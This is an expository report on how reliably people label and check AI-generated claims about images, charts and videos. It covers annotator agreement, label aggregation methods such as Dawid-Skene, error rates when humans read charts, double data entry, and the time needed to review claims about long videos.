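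Models also tended to repeat the annotators' mistakes. In the version with random objects, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for at least 51 of the roughly 140 absent objects that the annotators had wrongly marked as present (36%), but for at most 60 of the roughly 1,480 other absent objects (4%). People and models may both mistake parsley for broccoli, or the model may have learned from MSCOCO's labels during training. Either way, a model would be a poor second rater for these objects.

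Wrong labels can outnumber a good system's real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a way to make visual question answering faster. Of the answers its system gave after a single look, 234 were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of those were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 (24%) were real errors.

### SHEEP

SHEEP, the dataset by Mickus and colleagues, is unusually useful here because it keeps every annotator's marks. It has 20,000 responses to questions about images, 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. In each language, 2,300 are randomly chosen model outputs and 2,300 are outputs that an AI judge preselected to balance the error types better. In the other 400, people deliberately made a mistake (100 were written in that language and 300 were translated from the others).

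Three people marked each response. The annotators were mostly European university students, about 12 per language, who earned around €15 an hour and marked about 1,250 responses each over a month. The images and questions came from collections designed to cause model errors, with false premises or oddities such as three-legged cats, so the annotators may have disagreed more than they would have about ordinary photographs.

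Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on presence (whether a response contains any error) and on type with versions of Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Random outputs | Preselected outputs | Human-written errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Type, all responses | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type, where all three marked an error | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The alpha for presence is calculated as if "error" and "no error" were equally likely by chance. A value of 0.41 therefore means two annotators agreed about 70% of the time, and 0.57 means they agreed almost 80% of the time.

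Agreement on spans, the exact words at fault, was measured as the number of characters that two annotators both marked, divided by the number that either marked. It averaged 0.42 on the preselected outputs, or 0.31 if a match also required the annotators to choose the same type.

Each human-written response was supposed to contain exactly one mistake that annotators could detect from the image, so their agreement gives a rough estimate of recall. If annotators missed mistakes independently and all mistakes were equally hard, agreement of almost 80% would mean that each annotator marked something in about 88% of these responses. The true figure would be lower if some mistakes were harder than others. The 88% estimate is close to the roughly 90% for noun swaps in short captions. Agreement was lower on the models' own errors, which is consistent with planted errors being easier to judge, but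 could also be because the questions were more open.

Agreement also seems to depend on who did the marking. Agreement on presence in model outputs was 0.50 for Chinese and 0.32 for French. The images and questions came from the same pool in every language, so the difference more likely comes from the annotators' habits or the quality of the French text than from the images.

### Rules that decide the label

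SHEEP counts unverifiable claims as errors, so annotators had to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as an error under a picture of an ordinary tropical beach, even if the photographer really was in Thailand. They could accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background. This rule spares annotators from doing research and keeps lucky guesses from counting as correct descriptions.

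A rule that counts only contradictions as errors would accept the sentence about Thailand, and Saito and colleagues' "unknown" label would exclude it from scoring.

Hedged claims are harder to label. Mickus and colleagues exempt expressions of uncertainty because it is good for a model to admit doubt, but the detailed instructions told annotators to leave only the hedge unmarked and judge the claim behind it. If a model says "the dog seems to be asleep" about a dog with its eyes open, an annotator who remembers the general principle will mark nothing, while one who follows the detailed instructions will mark "asleep".

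Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, found that annotators applied some rules inconsistently. The guidelines asked them to mark the minimum that would have to change, but they sometimes marked correct details that accompanied a wrong one. They also marked some correct guesses about where a photograph was taken. Of all the characters that anyone marked, 80 to 86% were marked by only one of the three annotators. That suggests less agreement than an average overlap of 0.42 does, probably because one annotator who highlights a whole paragraph adds hundreds of characters to the count.

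### What to do with a split vote

The simplest way to handle a question with no single right answer is to label it "unknown" or "ambiguous". Neuhaus and Hein removed such questions from POPE, which made up between 8% and 11% of its items, depending on the version. With those questions removed, the scores don't measure how models handle doubtful cases, where a good answer might be "I can't tell". Raters can also use the label to avoid work, for example by calling small print unreadable without enlarging it.

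Labels can instead be probabilities. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition for error detectors based on SHEEP, gave each character of text a value of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on how many of the three annotators had marked it. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams took part. One score was the rank correlation between a detector's probabilities and the annotators' values, on which the best system averaged 0.58 across the four languages.

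This records how much annotators disagreed, but not why. A value of 0.33 may mean that one careful annotator found a real error, that one careless annotator marked a correct phrase, or that people read the picture differently. With only three annotators, the vote will be unanimous a quarter of the time even if exactly half of all people would mark the phrase. The competition's overlap score discarded the probabilities, because it treated every character with even one mark as part of an error.

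Models could in principle supply extra votes. When all five of Ehsan and colleagues' AI judges flagged a character, an average of 2.1 of the three annotators had marked it, compared with 0.1 when no judge flagged it. But most of those judges had been trained on the same annotators' labels. Singh and Pakrashi's eight image classifiers all gave the same answer on half of the tiny photographs, even though people disagreed about them.

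Adjudication produces a single label, and if the raters discuss their reasons, it often reveals why they disagreed. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three annotators rated text questions and then discussed every large difference until they agreed. Some had misunderstood a word or lacked the necessary knowledge, and some couldn't explain their own ratings afterwards. Discussion exposes mistakes well, but it takes time and pushes people to agree on questions that should stay open (specialists disagree about some medical images, for example). If a project publishes only the final label, readers can't tell that the raters disagreed.

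A cheaper option is to estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the votes accordingly. The best-known method is Dawid-Skene, from 1979. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two alternating steps. The first uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate how likely each possible label is for every item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The steps repeat until the numbers settle. For a single claim,

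odds that it is wrong = prior odds × product over raters of P(vote | claim wrong) / P(vote | claim right)

Suppose 15% of claims are wrong. Rater A catches 90% of errors and flags 2% of correct claims, while B and C each catch 50% and flag 1%. If A flags a claim and the other two accept it, the odds are

(0.15/0.85) × (0.90/0.02) × (0.50/0.99)² ≈ 2.0

or a 67% chance that the claim is wrong. A majority vote would have accepted it. If only 5% of claims were wrong, the same three votes would give 38%, and the method would accept the claim too.

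Dawid-Skene can be substantially more accurate than majority voting. In simulations with three votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that majority voting recovered 79% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88% when raters' error rates depended on the true answer, as they do when raters miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of videos with sound, used items that five people had labelled independently as a starting point for the method.

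*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that Dawid-Skene assumes every item has one true answer. If most raters judge left and right from the viewer's side and one judges from the subject's side, the method will estimate that this rater is often wrong about left and right. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, but it still assumes one true answer.

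The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three AI annotators, two of which share mistakes. Treating their votes as independent gives the opposite label from a calculation that accounts for the shared mistakes. In the example above, if human raters A, B and C all accept a claim, the method puts the chance that the claim is wrong at 0.5%, even if it contains the kind of error that all three tend to overlook.

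## Human accuracy tests on charts, tables and scanned documents

A sales chart usually comes from a table of numbers, so most claims about it are either right or wrong, which removes much of the ambiguity that divides raters over photographs. But checking those claims takes more care. A rater can confirm at a glance that there is a dog under a table, whereas 412.5 and 421.5 look alike and either could be the correct figure.

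A number in a caption can match one in the chart and still be wrong. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that extracts data from documents, catalogues errors that such software makes. It may swap the values of two series, copy values from a neighbouring chart with the same layout, or add an extra quarter with plausible figures. It may also get every number right but give the unit as thousands instead of millions. A rater who only checks that "412.5" appears in the chart would miss the swapped values and the wrong unit.

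Other claims contain numbers that appear nowhere in the source. To check that sales rose 40%, a rater has to find two values, possibly on different pages, and calculate the change. If the chart's bars have no printed values, the rater also has to estimate both by eye.

### Reading values by eye

In the first experiment in *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984), 51 people looked at two marked bars or bar segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. When both started from the same baseline, people could compare the positions of their ends, and typical errors were 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. When the segments sat at different heights in stacked bars, people had to compare lengths, and typical errors were 5 to 6.5 points. Errors of more than about 16 points were five times as common for lengths as for positions.

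In Cleveland and McGill's second experiment, people made typical errors of 3.9 points with pie charts, where they mainly judge angles, and 1.9 points with bar charts of the same data. (These figures are converted from the averages of logarithms in the paper.) Cleveland and McGill expected areas to be even harder to judge, because earlier research had found that people underestimate differences in area. People with technical jobs did no better than people without technical experience, so hiring analysts as raters may not reduce this kind of error.

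Later experiments mostly support the ranking. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the first experiment with online workers and again found that people judge positions more accurately than lengths. Their workers did worse with areas than with angles. *An experiment in graphical perception* tested six kinds of judgement and found that people judged position most accurately, then length, then angle and slope, then area. It also found that accuracy depends on how far apart the two objects being compared are, which matters when a caption compares the first bar in a chart with the last.

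The ranking describes an average person, however. Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks of Ranking*, had 109 online workers make 1,200 judgements each. The workers' median error was about 5 points for every type of chart. On average, they read bar charts about 2 points more accurately than the other types, but the typical difference between one person and another was at least as large. The average ranking of bar, pie, stacked bar and bubble charts would be expected to hold for only about 22% of people. A project that needs accurate readings might therefore gain more from testing its raters than from choosing which types of chart to give them.

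These figures come from quick judgements. Cleveland and McGill, like the later teams, told people not to measure anything, but a rater is free to measure.

### Checking that sales rose 40%

Suppose a caption claims that sales rose 40% between 2019 and 2022. The bar chart has no numbers on its bars, but its axis runs from 0 to 100 million dollars with a label every 20 million. (The example is invented.) The rater finds the two bars and estimates that the first reaches 50 and the second 70:

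growth = 70/50 − 1 = 40%

If the rater misreads each bar by 2 million, the answer can change a lot. Readings of 52 and 68 give 31%, and readings of 48 and 72 give 50%. Some misreadings partly cancel out, so the typical error is smaller. If *a* and *b* are the two values and *e* is the typical misreading of each, then

typical error in growth ≈ (b/a) × √((e/a)² + (e/b)²)

Here that is 1.4 × √(0.040² + 0.029²) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

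The rater could also compare the heights of the bars without reading the axis, which people can do even on a chart without axis labels, as *Data Verbalisation* (2025) illustrates. The 2019 bar is 71% as tall as the 2022 bar. A misjudgement of 3.5 points, at the upper end of what Cleveland and McGill found for positions, would put growth at 33% or 47%, so this method is about as inaccurate as the first. Rounding makes it worse. About 70% of the answers that Davis and colleagues collected were multiples of 5, and a rater who rounds 71% to 70% or 75% would calculate growth of 43% or 33%. The method also fails if the axis doesn't start at zero. If it started at 40, the 2022 bar would be three times as tall as the 2019 bar.

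The rater now needs a rule for how far the caption may differ from their own estimate. For the next table, we assume that true growth is 40% and that the rater's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points.

| Largest difference the rater accepts | Correct claim of 40% flagged | False claim of 50% caught | False claim of 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 48% | 78% | 98% |
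| 10 points | 15% | 50% | 92% |
| 15 points | 3% | 24% | 76% |

No rule in the table works well for the 50% claim, because the error is too close to the smallest difference the rater can see. A common arithmetic mistake, dividing the increase by the 2022 figure, is about as hard to catch. A model that makes it would get 29% instead of 40%, and a rater with a 15-point tolerance would usually accept that answer.

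The same misreading distorts a percentage change more when the bars are shorter. If sales had risen from 5 to 7 million on the same axis, misreading each bar by 2 million could turn the 40% rise into a 29% fall or a 200% rise. Raters should be able to mark such a claim as impossible to check by eye.

Measuring the chart with an on-screen ruler removes most of this error. If the chart is 300 pixels tall and the ruler is accurate to one pixel, the typical error in growth falls from 7 points to about 1. Enlarging the chart without measuring might help less. Heer and Bostock found that people estimated differences less accurately on charts only 40 pixels tall, but saw no significant gain from increasing the height beyond 80 pixels. They also found that gridlines improved accuracy.

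### How well people answer questions about charts and documents

Developers compare models with people by giving both the same questions. People do very well when the answer is printed on the page. For *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), workers wrote questions about scanned letters, forms and reports, most of them from 1960 to 2000, and copied each answer word for word from the page. Other workers then answered these questions without seeing the first answers, and the researchers dropped any question that a worker flagged as unclear. A few volunteers from the researchers' institution answered all 5,188 questions in the test set, and 94.4% of their answers exactly matched the recorded ones.

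A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for near matches, was 0.981 out of 1, so at most about 2% of the volunteers' answers were completely wrong. Many of the other mismatches were probably differences in spelling or format. But a near match can still be useless. For example, the phone number (910) 741-0673 copied with one wrong digit would get 93% of the credit.

Charts seem to be harder. For *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022), one crowdworker wrote questions with answers and another answered them independently. Their answers matched exactly for 61% of the questions. In a sample of 500, 79% matched when the researchers allowed for typing errors and variants such as "3$" and "3 dollars". If two people rarely give the same wrong answer, 79% agreement means each was right about 89% of the time.

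*CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested people on charts from scientific preprints. They correctly answered 92.1% of the questions about basic elements, such as axis labels, but only 80.5% of those that required combining information. The harder questions needed no specialist knowledge, so most of the mistakes plausibly came from misreading the chart or losing track between steps.

The evidence for an answer can also be spread over many pages. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about almost a century of US Treasury bulletins. The bulletins total 89,000 pages, their tables change units, and later issues often revise earlier figures. AI agents built on three leading models of March 2026 answered only 34.1% of the questions correctly on average, even when they could search the whole collection. A rater checking such an answer can't stop at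 the first table that contains the figure, because a later bulletin may have revised it.

Some human baselines rest on very little data. The one in *ChartQAPro* (2025) comes from one graduate student who answered 50 questions of each type. If a person gets 45 of 50 right, their true accuracy could be between about 78% and 97%, and another person's could be quite different.

Writing reliable questions also takes a lot of work. Thirteen annotators wrote the 1,162 questions in *ChartMuseum* (2025), and a reviewer answered each one independently before discussing any disagreement with its author. The project took about 400 hours, or 21 minutes per question. For *InterChart* (2025), six annotators reviewed machine-generated questions and discarded 52% of one set and 64% of another. They selected for variety as well as correctness, so those figures are not error rates. Two annotators checked every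 item in a third set, whose questions required several charts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71.

### Why noticing a false statement is different

Someone asked "What were sales in 2022?" has to look at the chart to answer, whereas someone who reads "sales reached $70 million in 2022" can accept the claim without looking. Even if they do look, the claim may influence what they see. A person who has just read "70" might accept that value for a bar that ends at 66, but the same person might have answered "about 65" if asked for the value.

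People answering a test question also know which detail to check. Someone checking a summary with 20 figures doesn't know which ones to doubt, and most or all of them may be right. The basic questions in *CharXiv* are slightly closer to this situation, because one in four asks for something that isn't in the chart. But at that rate, people soon learn to expect such questions, whereas a rater who has just confirmed 15 figures in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

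Checking is easier than answering in one respect. The claim already includes the year and the value, so the rater only has to notice a mismatch, not work out what to calculate. High scores on question sets therefore show that people can find the evidence, but not how often they make the effort when checking a claim.

Finding the evidence can also be difficult. In *DIAGRAMS* (2026), reviewers judged whether marked regions of a picture covered everything needed to answer a question. They agreed 87% of the time for charts from *ChartQA* (kappa 0.66) and 73% of the time for circuit diagrams (kappa 0.46). Interfaces that highlight the source of each claim would save raters some searching, but only if the highlights are complete.

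### Factual errors in chart captions

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people label errors in 1,187 chart captions from six captioning systems, creating a dataset of 5,323 sentences called CHOCOLATE. The annotators found factual errors in 52% of the sentences and 82% of the captions. The systems date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they are useful for studying the annotators.

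Besides the four types of error in the table below, annotators could mark information that doesn't come from the chart and sentences that make no sense. They also marked grammatical mistakes, which didn't count as factual errors. For a sample of captions, the researchers counted how many sentences mentioned a value, label, trend or magnitude, and how many of those got it wrong. The results for GPT-4V, the most accurate system overall, were as follows:

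| Type of error | Example | Wrong on VisText charts | Wrong on Pew charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The wrong turnout figure for a group of voters | 40% (17 of 42) | 8% (10 of 122) |
| Label | The wrong group named as having the highest turnout | 33% (17 of 51) | 9% (11 of 122) |
| Trend | "Increasing" for a decreasing turnout | 21% (11 of 53) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Magnitude | "Sharply" for a gentle decrease | 24% (4 of 17) | 33% (2 of 6) |

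GPT-4V got far more values right on charts from the Pew Research Center, probably because those charts usually have values printed on them. Printed values also help annotators, who had to estimate values by eye on the other charts. Their instructions defined a value error only as an incorrect number, without a tolerance, so two careful annotators could disagree about whether "48%" is wrong for a bar that ends at 50.

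The annotators were seven crowdworkers with long records of approved work who had passed two qualification tests. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.63, and their judgments matched the majority 91% of the time. Both figures are consistent with three people judging each sentence and all agreeing on about 72% of the sentences.

This gives a rough estimate of the share of errors each annotator caught. If annotators missed errors as often as they marked correct sentences as wrong, and made their mistakes independently, each judged about 90% of sentences correctly and caught about 90% of the errors. If all their mistakes were missed errors, each caught only about 80%. The true share is lower if they tended to miss the same errors. Half the sentences in these captions were wrong, so raters checking a much better model will probably catch a smaller share of its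 errors.

Huang and colleagues also created material that researchers could use to measure recall directly. To train an automatic detector, they turned questions and answers about charts into statements, then made false versions by swapping a value for another from the same column of the data or by replacing words such as "increase" with their opposites. Researchers could give one group of people summaries containing these statements and another group the original questions. Comparing the groups would show how much worse people are at noticing a wrong figure than at finding the right one.

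### Entering data twice

Medical researchers have long had to copy numbers from paper forms into databases. They can catch errors through double entry, in which two people type in the same form independently, or one person does it twice. A program lists the differences, so nobody has to notice them by eye, and someone settles each one by looking at the paper. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes double entry as far better at reducing errors, regardless of the typists' skill, than single entry, reading aloud or visual checking, which is the method most raters of AI captions use.

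Suppose a typist gets 1% of fields wrong, which is 100 errors in 10,000 fields. A reader who checks the entries by eye and catches 80% of the errors leaves 20. If a second typist with the same error rate independently enters the same data, both will get the same field wrong only about once, and even then they may type different wrong values. Comparing the two sets of entries therefore exposes almost every error.

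Double entry, in which two people type the same data and someone settles the differences, reduces errors but doesn't always eliminate them. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a systematic review, found 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields with single entry and 4 to 33 with double entry. Errors can remain when both typists misread the same bad handwriting or when the person settling the differences chooses the wrong value. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that 0.02% to 2.12% of entries at four sites were wrong before correction and 0% afterwards, though the 0% excludes any mistakes that both typists made.

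Software can also serve as the second reader. For *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed in the answers from questionnaires, and software read scans of the same forms. In a first comparison, the two versions differed on 2.67% of the answers, and staff corrected these using the paper originals.

The main drawback of double entry is the extra work, some of which comes after the typing. In *Human resource requirements for quality-assured electronic data capture*, a study of tuberculosis registers, staff had to revisit 6% of records in Cambodia and 39% in Viet Nam because the two entries differed.

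Automatic checks for implausible values cost less than a second blind check, which *Double–blind control of the data manager* argues is an avoidable expense. When researchers rechecked people's ages, they found one mistake in 800 randomly chosen questionnaires and 11 in 416 that a program had flagged. A program could similarly test whether the percentages in a caption add up to 100 and whether a stated growth rate follows from the values in the text. This would catch a model that divides by the wrong year's value, but not one that misreads a bar and then calculates correctly.

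To catch misread bars, a project could use a form of double entry. The rater would read the 2019 and 2022 values from the chart and type them in before seeing the caption, and a program would calculate the growth and compare it with the claim. The rater would then be answering questions, which people do well, and could not just agree with the model. This would be too slow for every figure in a long report, but feasible for the few that a decision depends on. It would still fail where the source misleads both the model and the rater, such as when a faded 8 on a scanned invoice looks like a 6.

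## Time records and reviews of claims about long videos

Unlike a chart, a video shows each piece of evidence for only a few seconds, and the rater seldom knows when it will appear. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 difficult questions about videos that average 11 minutes. A single frame is enough to answer 216 of them, and another 155 need less than 15 seconds of footage. The remaining 129 need longer stretches or evidence from distant parts of the video.

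To confirm that something never happens in a video, a rater has to watch all of it. Suppose a model writes that nobody drops anything in an hour-long recording of a restaurant kitchen. If someone drops a plate once and the rater skips a fifth of the recording, there is a 20% chance that the rater misses the drop. Looking through thumbnails taken every ten seconds is less reliable, because a three-second event has only a 30% chance of appearing in one.

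Many claims are true only if something never happens during part of the video. "The cook washes her hands before she first touches the chicken" is false if she also touched it ten minutes earlier, so finding one wash followed by one touch doesn't prove it. To check "The pan stays on the heat for ten minutes", a rater has to find the start and the end and confirm that nobody lifts the pan in between. The rater also has to remember the first moment, or write down its time, while looking for the second.

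### Watching time and time per claim

A simple model of the cost for one rater is

time = passes × video length / playback speed + claims × time per claim

where a pass is one viewing of the whole video, and the time per claim includes replaying the relevant moment. Suppose the description of the kitchen makes 20 claims and each takes two minutes to check:

| How the rater works | Watching | Checking claims | Total |
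|---|---|---|---|
| One pass for all 20 claims | 60 min | 40 min | 100 min |
| One pass at double speed | 30 min | 40 min | 70 min |
| One pass for every five claims | 240 min | 40 min | 280 min |
| One pass for every claim | 1,200 min | 40 min | almost 21 hours |
| Only a 30-second clip for each claim | 10 min | 40 min | 50 min |

The time it takes to check claims about an hour-long video depends most on how many times the reviewer has to watch it, which depends on how many claims they can keep in mind for the hour. Playing the video at double speed saves half an hour per viewing, but a three-second event then lasts only a second and a half.

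Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NeMo*, use a similar model for questions that ask when something appears in a video. In conventional annotation, one person watches the whole video to write a question and watches it again to mark the answer. A second person then watches it once to correct both. If T is the length of the video and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the working times of the three stages, the total is

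3T + S₁ + S₂ + S₃

If software writes the questions and marks the answers, only the last stage, checking, remains. It takes T + S₃, the length of the video plus the working time for that stage. For a one-hour video with invented working times of 10, 5 and 3 minutes for the three stages, conventional annotation takes 198 minutes and checking alone takes 63. The often-quoted three viewings therefore include writing and answering the question as well as checking.

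Hu and colleagues also had seven annotators produce 144 questions with answers, split equally among short videos, medium-length videos and videos longer than 15 minutes. Writing the questions and answers by hand took 15.9 hours (6.6 minutes per question), while checking machine-made ones took 3.5 hours (1.5 minutes per question).

These times are too short for one full viewing per question. Long videos in the benchmark average 30 minutes, so watching one for each of the 48 long-video questions would have taken about 24 hours. The annotators could have used one viewing for several questions, since the checked part of the benchmark has about eight questions per long video. Even then, watching every video once at normal speed would have taken about five hours. Unless the videos in this test were unusually short, the annotators must have skipped parts or sped up the playback.

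### What the recorded hours include

Three recent projects published their total hours of human work:

| Project | Hours of work | Hours of video | Work per hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VideoZeroBench* | about 200 | 25.6 | 8 hours |
| *OmniCompass* | 1,784 | 80.6 | 22 hours |
| *CineMME* | about 1,600 | about 40 (estimated from the median clip) | about 40 hours |

All three totals cover making the test items as well as checking them, so none is a price for checking alone.

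For *VideoZeroBench*, writing a question and marking its evidence took 5 to 10 minutes. People who had not written the question then checked it in two rounds of 3 to 5 minutes each. For the 608 candidate questions, these times add up to between 112 and 203 hours, so the reported total is at the top of the range. Checking took about half of that time.

Meng and colleagues say that reviewers watched the complete video again. A review time of 3 to 5 minutes per question is consistent with this, even though the average video lasts 11 minutes, because each video had about 4.4 candidate questions. Checking all of them took 13 to 22 minutes, which is enough for one full viewing plus between half a minute and two and a half minutes per question. A project with only one question per video would have needed a full viewing for every question.

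Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCompass*, had four annotators and a lead expert create three tasks for each of 820 videos: when something happens, where in the picture it is, and a multiple-choice question. Another three tasks for 240 of the videos required listening to the sound. Every task also had a second version that used a reference image to show which person or thing it was about. The 1,784 hours divide up as follows:

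| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Training the annotators | 64 |
| Creating the tasks | 896 |
| Annotators checking each other's work and correcting it | 320 |
| Lead expert's acceptance, corrections and rulings on disputes | 376 |
| Lead expert's final audit | 128 |

Checking and correcting took 824 hours, which was 46% of the total and about ten hours for each hour of video. These figures are rough because the researchers reconstructed them from dated project records, counting each working day as eight hours. The figures exclude computer processing and waiting time.

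Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CineMME*, worked with 975 short clips from films and similar material, none much longer than five minutes. Platform logs record about 850 hours of work on dialogue (what each line says, when it starts and ends, and whose face is speaking), 600 on questions about the plot, and 150 on a final audit. The dialogue work took about 94 minutes per clip. The average clip has about 25 lines, and watching a typical clip three times takes less than eight minutes, so nearly all of the dialogue work went into the individual lines.

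*CineMME* is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to check claims about long videos. Its total time is large because there are many details to check, whereas with a handful of claims about an hour-long video, most of the time is spent watching. In the kitchen example, watching the video and checking the details take equal time at 30 claims.

### How accurately people find the right moment

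People agree closely on when an action starts and ends in short videos. In *Know-Show* (Sugandhika, Li and colleagues, 2025), where the videos average 48 seconds, two annotators each independently marked samples the other had already labelled. Their start times differed by 0.4 on average and their end times by 0.7, presumably in seconds.

Such differences matter more for short events. As with marked words, a common measure of overlap is the time both people marked divided by the time either of them marked. Deviations of 0.4 and 0.7 seconds give an overlap of about 0.91 for a 12-second action, but only 0.67 to 0.75 for a 3.3-second event. The two deviations can also add up to more than a second, so a rater can't reliably reject "she waits for three seconds" if the true figure is four.

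Carelessness can cause much larger errors. *Know-Show* took many of its videos from an existing dataset, where some labels marked a door closing as lasting 10 to 25 seconds. Sugandhika and colleagues had their annotators correct these labels.

Four volunteers with a background in computer vision also answered a sample of the *Know-Show* questions. On 50 questions about which action came first or last and when, they named the right action 94.4% of the time, and their times were off by 0.7 on average. They could look through frames extracted from the video, which is easier than watching a recording once.

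Accuracy falls as videos get longer. Hu and colleagues asked people who had not seen the videos to find scenes that lasted about three seconds on average, and counted a scene as found if the overlap was above 0.7. People found 94% of the scenes in videos shorter than two and a half minutes, 91% in those of up to 15 minutes, and 82% in longer ones. The longest video in the benchmark lasts 68 minutes.

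With scenes this short, a one-second error could count as a failure. But when the researchers lowered the required overlap to 0.5, the figure for long videos rose only to about 85%, so people probably missed most of the remaining scenes or marked the wrong ones. The figure for long videos is uncertain because people answered only a tenth of the benchmark's questions, which would be about 30 on long videos. The videos are also artificial. Software joined loosely related clips from the same source, so people had no story to help them remember when things happened.

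The questions in *VideoZeroBench* are harder, because Meng and colleagues designed them to be too hard for current models. Twenty people who had not worked on the benchmark answered a sample of 50 questions and were right 67.6% of the time, with blank answers counted as wrong. They gave the right answer and also marked roughly the right moment 63.5% of the time, so few of their correct answers could have been guesses. They scored 64% on questions involving counting and 42% on those involving sound. Ten questions typically took them about an hour.

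These results suggest that projects will get many false alarms if they have a rater answer each question independently and flag every model answer that differs. A rater who is right 68% of the time would flag almost all of the model's wrong answers but also 32% of its correct ones. Showing the rater the model's answer first should reduce the false alarms, but as with charts, the rater may then accept the answer without looking closely.

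### Reviewers who see the earlier labels

*CineMME* reports high kappas, from 0.89 to 0.94, between annotators and reviewers who did not work separately. Software proposed the text, timing and speaker of each line, an annotator checked and corrected the proposals, and a reviewer then checked the result with the annotator's decisions in view. A reviewer who approved everything without playing the clip would have produced a kappa of 1. *CineMME* describes the figures as a measure of consistency between successive stages.

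The underlying percentages are still useful as a record of how often reviewers disagreed with annotators, which was on about 5% of decisions about text and timing and about 2% of those about speakers. If every disagreement corrected a real mistake and reviewers caught only half of the mistakes, the annotators were wrong on about 10% of the decisions about text and timing. Hiding the annotators' labels from reviewers for a random sample of clips, as in *Know-Show*, would let researchers measure this error rate instead of guessing it.

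Rejection rates give another rough idea of how many faults a check finds:

| Project | What reviewers did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *NeMo*, questions written by people | Changed the question | 9% |
| *NeMo*, questions written by a model | Changed the question | 17.5% |
| *VideoZeroBench* | Discarded the question | 18% |
| *OmniCompass* | Flagged the video | 43% |
| *CineMME* | Discarded the line of dialogue | 10% |

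A video in *OmniCompass* failed if either version of any of its three visual tasks had a fault. If faults in the three tasks were independent, a fault rate of 17% per task would be enough to produce the 43% failure rate. The 10% for *CineMME* covers only lines that were beyond repair. Its final records mark 44% of the software's transcripts as wrong and 48% of its timings as off by more than one second.

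These rates don't measure recall, because a low rate can mean good work or careless checking. Here too, a count of what a second reader found would be more informative. In *OmniCompass*, the annotators passed 466 of the 820 videos when they checked each other's work, and the lead expert then reviewed everything. But the published counts are cumulative and reach 820 after the expert's review, so we can't tell from them how many of the 466 still contained an error.

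### Checking only the clips a system selects

A system that answers questions about a long video can also present the clips it relied on. A rater who watches only those needs 50 minutes for the 20 claims about the kitchen, compared with 100 minutes for a full viewing. This works well for claims about what happens at one moment, such as the colour of the cook's apron when she opens the oven. It fails when the truth of a claim depends on the rest of the recording:

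| Claim | What the selected clip shows | What the rater can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The cook burns her hand once | She burns her hand | She burns it again half an hour later |
| Nobody drops anything | A quiet stretch of work | A waiter drops a plate |
| She washes her hands before she first touches the chicken | She washes them and then picks it up | She had already moved it to another shelf |
| The pan stays on the heat for ten minutes | The pan goes on and later comes off | Someone takes it off for a while in between |

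One video in *OmniCompass* is a 52-second basketball recording. Annotators asked when a player scores her first basket (between seconds 48 and 50) and how many points she scores in total (two). Someone who watches only those two seconds can confirm that she scores. To confirm that it is her first basket, they also have to watch the 48 seconds before it, and to confirm her total, they have to watch the last two seconds of the recording as well.

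The clips a model selects are also likely to reflect its mistakes. If it writes that the cook burns her hand once because it overlooked the second burn, it won't select the clip that shows the second burn. The rater then sees convincing evidence for a false claim, which may be worse than seeing no evidence, because the rater has no reason to keep looking.

*NeMo* carries a similar risk. Its software builds each video by adding filler scenes around the scene that contains the answer, and it avoids filler in which an automatic tagger has found the object in question. If the tagger misses a red umbrella in a filler scene, the video has a second correct answer that is not in the key. A checker who watches only the intended scene will approve the key, and one who skips through the rest may do so too. In *CineMME*, the agreement figures cover only lines of dialogue that speech-recognition software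 detected, so a line it missed would not lower them.

Reviewers who watch a long recording in full can still miss errors, either because their attention drifts or because catching the error requires outside knowledge, as with the biology mistake that all 12 EduPanel experts accepted.

A project can check selected clips from every video and also have a random sample watched in full. For 100 recordings like the one from the kitchen, checking only clips takes about 83 hours and watching everything takes 167. Checking clips from all 100 and having someone else watch ten in full takes 100 hours. If the second viewers find six errors that the clip checks missed, there are probably about 60 such errors in the whole set, although with so few found, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 130. The estimate will also be too low if the second viewers miss some errors.

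Checking the sample gives an estimate of the errors in the other 90 recordings but doesn't remove them. Reviewers can catch many of those errors with less work by sorting the claims first. One person watches the whole recording to check only the claims with words such as "never", "only", "first" or "throughout", and reviewers can check the rest from clips.

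## Reader studies of medical, scientific and species images

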